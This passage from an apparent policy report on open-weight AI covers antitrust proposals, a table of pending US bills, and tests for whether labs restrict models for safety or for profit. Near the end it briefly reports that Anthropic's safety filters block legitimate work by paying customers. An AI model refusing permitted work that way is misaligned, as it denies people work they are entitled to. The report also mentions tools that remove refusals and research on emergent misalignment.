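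Leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes that laboratories claiming this protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. Developers could then plan around future American releases, which they cannot do while each release is a one-off.

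The released models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and not so close to the frontier that they gave away the laboratories' advantage. The institute concedes that this range may be narrow. A release schedule could also put pressure on the evaluators, since a failed test would make a laboratory miss a release it owed the public. The protection would have to be narrow enough to prevent the cartel that von Thun fears.

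### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law on the safety of frontier models. The accord that leading companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). The table draws on Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Lau and colleagues, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The third column is based on the main provisions, so amendments could change it.

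| Proposal | Main provisions | Likely effect on open weights | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Audits and incident reports; emergency power to suspend a model | Could stop a release but not recall copies | Introduced in June; Representative Lori Trahan is revising it |
| Senate draft | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models; overrides state AI laws | Could stop a release | Under negotiation in September |
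| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut their systems down | Hard to comply with once others run copies | Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for it |
| SAFE AI Act | Government-led testing; ban on software meant to bypass safety controls | Might cover tools that remove refusals | Part of Senator Mark Warner's July framework |
| Open-source promotion bill | Promotes American open models and publicises risks of Chinese ones | Encourages American releases | Advancing in September |

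Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, when any bills the current Congress has not passed will expire. Sponsors can reintroduce them, but AP expects Trump to resist anything that might slow the industry. Lobbying has already begun. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance had argued that open-weight models lower costs across many industries. Lawmakers from both parties were also trying to add limits on chip exports, one of the measures Amodei wanted, to the annual defence bill.

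### Telling the motives apart

Companies' stated reasons are weak evidence, because safety sounds better than profit. Their conduct can reveal more:

1. Does the restriction match the dangerous ability?
2. Does the company lift it when the risk has passed?
3. Does the company still publish its safety research?
4. Does the company accept the rule when it is costly?

OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 does poorly on the first question, since the company sold access to the model's abilities while hiding details useful mainly to competitors. It does little better on the second. In the 2025 transparency index, OpenAI still scored zero for basic information about its flagship model, such as size and architecture. Yet it had published both for gpt-oss, which suggests that it did not consider such facts dangerous in themselves. OpenAI did publish safety work, including an account of GPT-4's risks and,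 later, its research on emergent misalignment. The fourth question hardly applies, because the secrecy protected OpenAI's revenue. These answers are consistent with Sutskever's own ranking of the reasons, which put competition first.

Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos match the danger much better, since the public version of the same model differs mainly in its safeguards against risky uses. Anthropic also relaxed the restrictions over time, first by releasing that public version and then by giving more defenders access. In his statement, Amodei cites research by Anthropic and AE Studio on making open-weight models safer, which could help competitors.

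The restrictions have also been costly, because the filters block legitimate work by paying customers. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic used words about risk, regulation or restrictions about eight times as often as OpenAI that year. Critics accused Anthropic of helping to provoke the government order that led it to switch off its newest models. If the critics are right, the warnings were poor marketing, although they also advertised how powerful the models were. Anthropic objected to the order, but not to the government having the power to block unsafe releases.

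Safety is a weaker explanation for why Anthropic keeps its older models closed. Since GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5 in AISI's simulated attack, publishing Opus 4.5's weights would probably add little to what hackers can already download. It might still add risk in biology, which that test did not cover. Without evidence of such a risk, protecting revenue and preventing distillation are the more likely reasons to keep those weights closed.
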